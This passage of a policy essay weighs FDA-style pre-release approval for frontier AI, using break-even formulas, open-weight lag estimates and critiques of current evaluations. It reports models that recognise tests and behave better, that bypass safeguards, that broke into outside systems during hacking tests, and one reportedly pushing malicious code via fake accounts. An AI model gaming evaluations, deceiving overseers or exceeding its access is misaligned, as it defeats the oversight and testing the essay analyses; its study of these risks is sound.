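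Most of the drug disasters that critics and defenders argue about were around this size or smaller. Oraflex, for instance, killed 11 Americans, and the asthma inhaler killed about 3,500 children. The critics therefore have a strong case against long trials for drugs that save many lives.

The case against delay is weaker for other drugs. The sum above assumes that the drug works. If the chance of that is only 30 percent, the expected number of lives lost to the delay falls to 900. Many drugs also save no lives at all. Thalidomide was a sedative, so its *B* was close to zero, and even a small chance of harm was a good reason to wait. Montazerhodjat and Lo's Bayesian analysis of drug trials similarly supports requiring less evidence for drugs that treat deadlier diseases.

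Regulators can also estimate *p* much better for drugs than for AI. Carpenter and Ezell point out that drug regulators usually know what might go wrong, such as liver damage, and that trials are large enough to show how often it does. Regulators can then estimate *p* by counting injured patients. Frontier AI involves what economists call Knightian uncertainty, where nobody has a sound basis for assigning probabilities to the possible harms, so any estimate of *p* for an AI catastrophe is mostly a matter of judgement.

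Some AI harms are more like drug harms. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice, the number of victims grows gradually and the company can switch it off, so *L* stays small and a long delay is hard to justify. But a pathogen that someone designed with an AI model would keep spreading after the company switched the model off.

### When others catch up

Even if testing catches a dangerous model, the catastrophe may still happen if a developer outside the regulator's reach releases a similar one. So *q* has to be the chance that testing prevents the catastrophe, which is lower than the chance that it catches one dangerous model. Suppose testing catches the model half the time, but in half of those cases a rival's model causes the catastrophe anyway. Then *q* falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the break-even probability doubles from 0.6 to 1.2 percent.

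The rivals that matter most here are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured their lag by finding the first day a publicly available closed model matched each one's score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

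The research group Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged the frontier by an average of four months between January and May 2026. The lag in hacking ability may be longer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, put it at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared a newer Chinese model, GLM-5.3, with the closed models on Epoch AI's hacking index.

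| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking ability | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking ability | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open-weight model | 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best American open-weight model | 6 months |

A 30-day review would be shorter than any of these lags, but it could use up much of the shorter ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out in November, only 64 days after Fable 5.1. If the government had held Fable 5.1 back for another 30 days, the public would have had it for about a month before an open-weight equivalent arrived.

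Project Glasswing gives some idea of what defenders can do with a delay. Its partners had been given Mythos Preview about five months before Anthropic published its analysis of GLM-5.3, another model that can build complete cyberattacks on its own. They used this head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's researchers also got around GLM-5.3's safeguards with simple techniques in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated attempts.

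Anthropic has an interest in showing that its decision was right. Flaws must also be fixed after they are found, and attackers can learn from the fixes. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update. So a head start mainly protects people whose software is updated in time.

The formula can include this benefit. Suppose a rival will release an equally dangerous model in a few months, with a 1 percent chance of killing a million people, or an expected loss of 10,000 lives. If the extra 30 days let defenders cut that loss by 30 percent, they would save an expected 3,000 lives, enough to make up for the delay even if the test found nothing.

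### How much time does a pause buy?

Anthropic also tried slowing down earlier in the process when it said in November 2026 that it would delay training its next model by six weeks while continuing its research. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

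Waiting before using a new model for AI research has more effect, because AI companies increasingly use their models to build better ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait, and Amodei has proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates the effects if companies kept to these rules throughout the period when AI comes to automate its own development:

| Wait before a new model can do AI research | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
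|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It estimates that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delay is limited because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. These estimates all depend on one model of how AI progress might accelerate, so they don't independently confirm each other.

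On the same figures, a delay also does less harm. If a six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by three days, it probably postpones the most valuable medical uses of later models by about three days too, even though users may wait six weeks for the next model.

A pause also doesn't make a model safer unless someone uses the time to improve it. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk depends on how developers train, test and protect their models, and isn't fixed like the odds in a roll of dice. If so, *p* is partly under developers' control, and a company that expects a demanding test has a reason to lower *p* beforehand. Lifland, who is less optimistic, thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement.

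### Growth, longer lives and extinction

Economists and philosophers have studied a larger version of the same trade-off, in which AI could transform living standards or kill everyone. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but brings a 1 percent chance of human extinction for each year people use it. He made up the risk figure to show how the trade-off works.

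In this model, people should keep using AI until a year of life is worth 10 times average annual consumption, which is the growth rate divided by the extinction risk (10% ÷ 1%). In the United States today, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so the ratio is roughly 6. The ratio rises as people get richer, because an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more.

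How fast the value of a year of life rises depends on a number called γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount. The value of a year of life is then 6 + ln(*c*), where *c* is consumption compared with today. It reaches the target of 10 when *c* is e⁴, or about 55. That takes 40 years of 10 percent growth, during which the chance of extinction is 33 percent. If γ is 2, the value is 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is 57 percent higher than today. That takes 4.5 years, and the chance of extinction is 4 percent. If the annual risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the target falls to 5, which is already below today's value of 6, so people should not use the AI at all.

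Jones then considers a single decision about whether to adopt AI and face the whole extinction risk at once, or never adopt it. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or more, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction, because there is a limit to how much consumption can improve life. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because people would be risking years of life to gain more of them. In the model, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. So the medical benefits that FDA critics emphasise are also the best argument for accepting risk from AI.

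Jones leaves out the possibility that safety research lowers the risk during a delay. He also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, though many people would consider extinction much worse. Houlden (2024) adds pauses to the model from *The AI Dilemma*. After he corrected a coding error in 2025, a pause was the best choice in some cases in the extended model.

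The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes up timing directly in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026). He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. The average person now has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would cut everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

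(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

or when *x* is below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent. These results count only people who are already alive, and a higher average life expectancy doesn't by itself make such a gamble acceptable. Bostrom leaves future generations for another paper. Counting them could justify much longer delays, since extinction would prevent all of their lives.

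The 97 percent limit applies to a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, so it has little bearing on whether to wait a month. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day from all causes. Suppose a new model could prevent all of those deaths from the day of its release. During a 30-day test, 5.1 million people would die whom the model could have saved. If the test had an even chance of preventing the extinction of 8 billion people, it would still save more lives than it lost, on average, as long as the probability of extinction without the test was above about 0.13 percent. Someone could therefore accept a very high risk rather than give up superintelligence forever, and also insist on a short test.

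When Bostrom includes the option to wait, the best delay is usually short. If the initial risk is low, launching immediately is best unless safety improves exceptionally fast. If the risk is higher, the best delay is typically a few years, because people keep dying in the meantime and safety research eventually slows. He expects safety to improve fastest soon after the system exists, when researchers can study it directly, so he favours building it quickly and then pausing briefly before launch.

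Bostrom also models safety tests in which a system with a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe fails 20 percent of the time. Developers test again each time they cut the risk by a fifth. Such tests can identify a very dangerous system but can't reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. They still improve the expected outcome, because developers launch sooner after repeated passes and wait longer after repeated failures. Bostrom adds that the tests help only if decision-makers act on the results, which is the usual argument for giving a regulator a veto.

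### Can a tiny probability justify anything?

When *L* is very large, almost any delay can look worthwhile. With 8 billion lives at stake and the original values of *B* and *q*, a 30-day test breaks even at a catastrophe probability of about 1 in 1.3 million, and a ten-year delay at about 1 in 11,000. Nobody can estimate the risk from an AI model precisely enough to tell whether it is above or below such figures.

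In *Rules for Robots*, a paper from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, Broughel warns policymakers to avoid "Pascal's mugging". In this thought experiment, a stranger threatens to use magic powers to kill an astronomical number of people unless you hand over your wallet. The threat is almost certainly empty, but if the number is large enough, multiplying it by even a tiny probability means you should pay. Broughel accepts that existential risks deserve attention, but wants regulators to give them priority only after someone has shown that the danger is large enough. Similarly, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a rule of always guarding against the worst case gives no guidance, because regulation can lead to disasters too, and that vivid dangers make people forget how unlikely they are.

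Some supporters of AI regulation do make arguments open to this objection. Winter and Bullock write in *Radical Optionality* that if governments believe transformative AI may be near, "virtually anything they can do to even marginally improve the odds" is worth the cost. But they use this argument only to support measures that would burden companies little, such as reporting rules and building the government's capacity to test models. They reject the precautionary principle partly because it doesn't tell regulators what to regulate.

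One reply to Broughel is that a short test can be justified without relying on a tiny probability. If a catastrophe would kill a million people, the 30-day test in the example is worthwhile only when the risk per model is above 0.6 percent. People regularly take precautions against less likely dangers, such as house fires. The objection is much stronger against long delays justified only by a remote chance of extinction.

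Opponents of delay can also use huge numbers. In Jones's model, if γ is 1 or less, people should accept any chance of extinction short of certainty in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds this result unappealing, and it is a reason to distrust any argument in which one enormous number outweighs everything else.

A delay might itself cause a catastrophe, for instance by letting a more reckless developer take the lead. If the chance of that is *r*, the test pays when

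(*q* × *p* − *r*) × *L* > *B* × *d*

When *L* is in the billions, the right-hand side hardly matters, and the case for testing depends almost entirely on whether the test prevents more catastrophes than it causes. A supporter of testing then has to show that *q* × *p* is larger than *r*, and arguing for a larger *L* isn't enough. Critics have a better objection than the deaths from a 30-day wait if they can show that American testing would let someone more dangerous take the lead.

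### Which inputs decide the answer?

The table changes one input at a time from the original example, in which the break-even probability is 0.6 percent.

| Input | Lower value | Break-even probability | Higher value | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *B*, lives lost per day of delay | 10 | 0.06% | 300 | 1.8% |
| *d*, days of delay | 14 | 0.28% | 90 | 1.8% |
| *q*, chance that testing prevents the catastrophe | 0.1 | 3% | 0.9 | 0.33% |
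| *L*, lives lost in the catastrophe | 10,000 | 60% | 8 billion | 0.000075% |

The size of the catastrophe has by far the largest effect, and *p* is the input people disagree about most. Someone who puts the risk at 1 percent per model should support the 30-day test if the catastrophe would kill more than 600,000 people, while someone who puts it at 1 in 10,000 should support the test only if the catastrophe would kill more than 60 million. These two people could agree about the FDA and about how many people die because of each day of delay, and still disagree about testing AI.

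The length of the delay matters less while reviews stay short. But if a review took seven and a half years, as long as the drug pipeline, the break-even probability for a catastrophe that kills a million people would be about 55 percent. The quality of the test can matter just as much. If the test had only a 1 percent chance of preventing the catastrophe, a 30-day delay would still be justified only if the risk were at least 30 percent.

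## Can tests tell a dangerous AI model from a safe one?

A test that can't detect a dangerous model delays useful ones without preventing harm, so supporters of pre-release approval need good tests as much as its critics do. Drug regulators rely on clinical trials, which scientists have refined over most of a century. AI developers have tests that work well for some dangers and hardly at all for others.

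### Five conditions that drugs meet

Carpenter and Ezell set out the main conditions a regulator needs before it can require tests and base a veto on the results: an identifiable product, identifiable firms, known harms that occur at measurable rates, and testing and development that outsiders can observe.

Drugs meet the first condition. Patients who take an approved drug get the same molecule as the volunteers in its trials, so researchers can pool results from thousands of people and apply them to the next patient. AI models, however, change after testing. Customers can fine-tune a model, or train it further on new examples, which can add skills or weaken its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. They can also connect it to software tools that let it do more. A regulator would have to decide which of these changes create a new product. Counting every change would bring in an enormous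 number of applications, but if the regulator reviewed only the original model, the results might not apply to the versions people use.

Testing is harder when a model's weights are open, because anyone who downloads the model can remove its filters and alter it where the developer can't see. Testers therefore have to consider both what the model does at release and what other people could turn it into. They can try altering it themselves before release, but they can't anticipate every technique someone will invent later.

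AI meets the second condition fairly well for now, since few companies can afford to train a frontier model. Carpenter and Ezell warn that cheaper methods could allow many smaller organisations to do so. A company may also offer the public a model that another company trained. It may choose its own safeguards while knowing much less about the model than the developer does and having fewer staff to test it.

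The third condition is the hardest for AI to meet. Red teamers can only look for dangers that somebody has imagined, whereas drug reviewers already know to look for liver damage. Carpenter and Ezell compare red teaming to the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

AI developers have an advantage over drug companies in testing for dangers they can name, because they can run far more tests than a drug company can run on patients. If 3,000 people take a drug and none dies, researchers can be about 95 percent sure that it kills fewer than 1 in 1,000. By the same rule, a model that gets through a million test conversations without a serious failure probably fails less than 3 times in a million. But if the public sends it a billion requests a day, that rate would still allow up to 3,000 failures a day.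 The estimate also assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones.

Drug trials are hard to hide, because companies register drugs with the FDA before testing them on people, and hospitals, funders and statisticians all take part. But AI developers can run tests on their own computers without telling anyone. Even drug oversight is incomplete, because companies often leave follow-up studies unfinished. For the drugs approved in 2008, they had completed only 26 of 85 studies after five years. Bank regulators watch a secretive industry closely, but American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, while CAISI had about 30 staff in May 2026.

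Finally, it's hard to develop and sell a drug secretly, since doctors have to prescribe it and insurers have to pay for it, but an AI model can be valuable to its developer before it has any customers. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that data centre operators could spot large training runs from the computing power they use. This method would miss small modifications to existing models and require cooperation from other countries.

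Carpenter and Ezell stressed in 2024 that AI might meet the conditions later. Testers have learned a good deal since then, especially about biology and hacking.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

An AI model's written answers about biology may not show whether it can help someone do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial that tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. All of them could search the internet, and one of the two groups could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025 with their safety filters switched off.

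Participants worked alone in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their tasks modelled the main steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless gene-therapy virus. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them. The table compares the share of participants who completed the three core tasks with the share people had expected.

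| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

That is 4 people out of 77 with AI and 5 out of 76 without. The AI group did better on some other measures. In that group, 69 percent grew cells successfully, compared with 55 percent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also had more people complete 21 of the 22 tracked steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

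The result is somewhat reassuring about 2025 models, but so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting it. By a standard formula, raising that chance to 90 percent would take about 440 people in each group, nearly six times as many as the trial had.

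A drug company has to show that its drug works, so a weak trial usually hurts the company. When a trial looks for danger instead, a weak design helps the developer, because the product looks safe if researchers find nothing. A regulator would therefore need to say in advance how large an effect the trial must be able to rule out.

Uplift trials like this one also take time. Nearly eight months passed between the first session and publication, more than half of the 10 to 15 months that a model is typically in use. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, since newer models, better tools and more practised users could all lead to more damage. Dario Amodei has since said that Anthropic saw "concerning results in bio uplift trials", in a post quoted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Outsiders can check the public trial's methods more easily than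 those of Anthropic's trials, but Anthropic's may cover more capable models.

Simulations are a quicker alternative. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which OpenAI's model had to carry out laboratory work on harmless organisms by itself. In another test, the model predicted the results of academics' unpublished experiments, so it could not have memorised the answers. Both tests help compare one model with the next, but Hong's trial is a reason to doubt that good results on a computer carry over to a laboratory.

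Testing a model's safeguards is easier. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) states that an early version with its external filters switched off rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request in the test. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the public might have been protected even without the fix. But the test did lead to a fix, and OpenAI released the model only 22 days after SecureBio got access.

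### Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk report

No single test can settle whether some dangers are present, so assessing them takes an argument that draws on many kinds of evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes such an argument about misalignment, where a model behaves in ways its developers did not intend. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment it knows about should do little harm, and that undetected severe misalignment is very unlikely. It also argues that safeguards such as monitoring would probably prevent a catastrophe in most of the remaining cases.

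METR reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

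The review was fairly light and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, but removed nothing. The reviewers' reasoning will also soon be out of date. If a model is safe mainly because it can't do much damage, each more capable model needs a new argument.

METR had much more access for a second review, which covered the risks of using AI to automate research. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the risk of catastrophe was low, but the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that the same section of an earlier report did not adequately support its conclusion.

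Part of the difficulty is that models now score too highly on some tests for the results to tell them apart. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability have saturated in this way. It also mentions a gap in the company's chemical and biological filters that the company didn't notice for eleven months. Testing the filters only once, before release, would not have caught a fault that appeared later.

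Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusions either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. The FDA also keeps drug companies' trade secrets confidential, but it can refuse approval based on what it has seen, whereas METR can only publish its opinion.

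### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a drug, which acts the same way inside and outside a trial, an AI model may be able to tell a test from ordinary use and may behave better during the test. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness of being tested than the company's previous model, GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's risk report lists among its limitations the possibility that such awareness is more common than the company believes.

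Researchers therefore struggle to interpret good results. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute both found that some newer models behaved better in tests than Mythos 5 had. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects tests to become more misleading over time, and so regards steady scores as a sign that developers are losing ground.

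A test could be much less informative if dangerous models recognise it and behave well. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and a test catches 80 percent of dangerous models while wrongly failing 10 percent of safe ones. A model that passes has about a 2.4 percent chance of being dangerous. If half of the dangerous models that would have failed recognise the test and behave well, that chance rises to about 7 percent. This is still below the 10 percent chance before testing, but the reduction is much smaller than the test's designers think. The test also catches only half as many dangerous models, which doubles the break-even probability for a delay.

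Awareness of being tested matters most for tests of how a model chooses to behave. A model could also hold back in a test of its abilities, though Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says there are no settled methods for measuring the risk that AI might undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has made a model safer or only taught it to do well on those tests.

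### Harm before release

An unapproved drug can injure the volunteers in its trials but rarely endangers anyone else. If it fails, it isn't sold, and thieves have little use for it. An AI model, however, is a set of files that a thief could copy and run without any safeguards, and its developer may use it internally for months before release. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether a company should need approval earlier, for instance before a large training run.

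Tests themselves can harm outsiders who, unlike volunteers in a drug trial, have not agreed to any risk. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during tests of hacking ability. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts and discovered the fourth in August. It then scanned 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

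Concern has grown about the gap between public and internal models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some suggested keeping the most advanced models for internal use, and others wanted the companies to stop training new ones.

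Mills's sources are anonymous, and some may be arguing for a particular policy. But Mills also quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Anthropic goes further in its risk report, arguing that misaligned models are more likely to cause a catastrophe when the company uses them than when customers do. A veto at release would do little to reduce the danger from internal use, and might increase it if companies responded by using their best models internally for longer.

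Outsiders can examine how companies use AI internally if the companies let them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. All four companies took part voluntarily.

### Would a legal requirement improve the tests?

Supporters of regulation point out that the FDA did not start with good tests either. The first federal drug law, in 1906, only let the government act against products already on sale. Congress passed the stricter laws of 1938 and 1962 while pharmacologists and statisticians were still working out how to run reliable trials. Carpenter and Ezell describe regulation and trial science as developing together. Companies had a reason to test more carefully because approval depended on it, and the FDA's experience later encouraged the use of surrogate endpoints.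 European regulators once accepted weaker evidence but eventually moved towards American standards.

This history supports a legal requirement for testing, but it doesn't show that the requirement would produce good tests soon. Some of the progress in drug testing came from work outside regulation, such as the National Cancer Institute's research on cancer drugs. The progress also took most of a century, while AI developers release new models every few months. Drug regulators also learned from disasters such as Elixir Sulfanilamide and thalidomide. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that society might not recover from the worst AI disasters, so AI regulators can't count on learning from them.

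Critics can add that companies may learn to pass a required test without making their products safer. Cotra thinks calls for outside auditors put "the cart before the horse", because companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that anyone could verify. If she is right, requiring companies to publish detailed evidence would improve the science of testing more than setting an early pass mark would. METR's reviews in 2026 give this view some support, because they exposed weaknesses in Anthropic's methods even though METR had no power to block a model.

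### Which dangers can a regulator test for now?

| Question | Can tests answer it in 2026? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model break into computer systems? | Largely | Computers can run and score many attempts |
| Do its filters stop known kinds of misuse? | Largely | Testers can try them directly, though new ways around them may appear |
| Could it help a novice make a biological weapon? | Partly | Written tests may mislead, and laboratory trials are slow and need many people |
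| How much could it speed up AI research? | Partly | The best tests have saturated, and companies keep much of the evidence secret |
| Would it act against its developers' wishes? | Hardly | It may recognise the test, and researchers have no settled method |
| Could it do a kind of harm that nobody has foreseen? | No | Testers don't know what to look for |

A regulator could reasonably set a pass mark for the first two questions, but would still have to decide how much danger to accept. For example, OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached its "Critical" threshold for hacking ability, but released the model with stronger safeguards, according to system card passages that Mowshowitz quotes. For biological weapons, a regulator could combine quick tests before release with larger laboratory trials that continue afterwards. An attempt to evade its developers' control during a test is a good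 reason to hold a model back, but a model that behaves well may still be dangerous.

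## What would AI testing look like if it followed the reforms proposed for drug approval?

Many critics of the FDA would keep its tests but make them faster or cheaper. They have proposed review deadlines, recognition of foreign approvals, conditional approval and fewer trials. Governments have tried most of these reforms, and each has a rough counterpart for AI.

### Deadlines paid for by fees

Before 1992, the FDA often took more than two years to approve a new drug, partly because it had too few reviewers. A law passed that year let the agency charge companies fees and hire more staff in exchange for meeting deadlines. The GAO found that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001. Philipson's estimates suggest that patients gained more from faster approval than they lost.

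If the FDA misses a deadline, the company keeps waiting, and the agency has to report the failure to Congress. The fees have drawbacks too. Companies negotiate the agency's goals with it every five years, which gives them a say in how their own regulator works. Until 2002, the FDA couldn't spend the fees on monitoring drugs after approval.

CAISI is short of staff, much as the FDA was before 1992. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) puts CAISI's budget at $15 million, says this is too little to assess models systematically, and calls for at least $100 million a year. A draft House bill would have provided $300 million over three years, according to Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*.

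Fees could cover the same amount. If five companies each released three major models a year, raising $100 million would require a fee of about $6.7 million per model. The FDA charged about $4.7 million to review a new drug application in the 2026 fiscal year. Three fees of $6.7 million would take 4 percent of the annual revenue of an AI company that earned $500 million, but a negligible share of the largest companies' revenue. The FDA waives the fee for a small company's first application, and CAISI could do the same.

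Money alone would not solve the problem. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that computing power for tests is fairly cheap, but that experts and secure facilities for classified work are scarce. CAISI has to compete for those experts with the companies it tests, and then has to keep them. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, Dean Ball writes that officials fired a new CAISI director within days and that CAISI's staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the crisis over Mythos.

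### Accepting another country's tests

Critics often ask why Americans should wait for a drug that Europeans already take. In June 2026, the FDA approved a sunscreen ingredient that people in Europe and Asia had used for years. A 2015 Senate bill would have given the agency 30 days to decide on drugs that certain other countries had approved, but Congress did not pass it. Britain's regulator has relied on decisions by the FDA, the European Union and several others since January 2024, and it aims to decide the simplest cases within 60 days.

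A country that automatically recognizes foreign approvals risks adopting other regulators' mistakes. Thalidomide was already on sale in West Germany and Britain when its sponsor applied to the FDA in 1960, so automatic recognition would have let it into the United States.

For AI, the obvious partner is Britain's AI Security Institute. Anthropic already submits models to both the institute and CAISI before release. Recognizing another country's test results makes more sense for AI than for drugs in one way, because both countries can test the same model without having to account for differences between patients. But some AI tests rely on classified information that governments may not share.

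How a government combines the testers' results matters a great deal. Suppose each tester catches 80 percent of dangerous models and wrongly fails 10 percent of safe ones, and the testers' mistakes are independent.

| Rule | Dangerous models caught | Safe models held back |
|---|---|---|
| One tester decides | 80% | 10% |
| Clearance from either tester is enough | 64% | 1% |
| Both testers must clear the model | 96% | 19% |

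Critics of drug approval usually want the middle rule, which nearly eliminates wrongful delay but lets more harmful products through. That rule suits drugs for deadly diseases, but the last rule is probably better for a model that might help someone start a pandemic. Both testers could work at the same time, so the last rule would take no longer. In practice, the testers would make some of the same mistakes because they use similar methods, so the rules would differ less in their results.

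### Release now, confirm later

The FDA created accelerated approval, which relies on surrogate endpoints, in 1992, largely in response to AIDS. The results are mixed. In a 2024 *JAMA* paper, Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff followed 46 uses of cancer drugs for more than five years after accelerated approval. Only 20 (43 percent) had shown a benefit to survival or quality of life in confirmatory trials.

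Removing a drug that fails can also take years. The FDA approved Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A larger trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023. In 2022, Congress responded to delays like this by letting the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before granting accelerated approval.

The AI equivalent is a staged release. Project Glasswing and the 13-day preview of GPT-5.6 both gave a limited group early access, though neither followed a legal procedure. A regulator could allow a wider release on condition that the developer monitors misuse and has already started a slower study, such as a laboratory trial with novices. Permission would lapse on a fixed date unless the developer delivered the results. This would avoid the problem with drugs, where companies keep their approval while they put off follow-up studies.

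Since nobody can recall a downloaded model, open-weight models would need the full test first.

### The FDA's changes since 2025

In June 2025, the FDA announced national priority vouchers, which are meant to cut its review from 10–12 months to one or two. Reviewers from different offices read the application and then meet for a day to discuss it. Part of the reduction comes from starting earlier, because the company must submit its manufacturing data and draft label at least 60 days before the rest of the application. The first approval, in December 2025, took about two months. It was for a version of Augmentin, an antibiotic that doctors have used for decades, so it is weak evidence that the FDA can safely review a new drug that fast.

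Officials choose which companies get vouchers for faster review, and their criteria include making drugs in America and lowering prices. In November 2025, Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk received vouchers for obesity drugs on the day they announced a price deal with the White House. An AI regulator could offer similar vouchers for models that help defend computer systems, but this would invite the same bargaining, and a company might get a quick review because it had pleased the president.

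The plausible mechanism pathway, which FDA leaders described in November 2025, is for treatments tailored to so few patients that an ordinary trial is impossible. Their example was a baby with a rare liver disorder, whose doctors designed a gene-editing treatment for his mutation in about six months. Under the pathway, the developer shows that the treatment corrects a known cause of the disease and that a few patients in a row improve. The FDA can then approve the underlying method and collect data afterwards, instead of asking for a new trial for each mutation.

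A regulator could treat versions of an AI model in a similar way, testing the original and its safeguards thoroughly and then exempting small changes from full testing. But while biologists can check whether they have corrected a gene, nobody can yet look inside a model and confirm that a change has left its behaviour safe. Changed versions would therefore still need quick tests of their most dangerous abilities.

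The third change is the FDA's new default of one main trial plus confirmatory evidence. A useless drug is much more likely to pass one trial than two, so the quality of the confirmatory evidence matters a lot. It will take years to learn how the drugs approved this way turn out.

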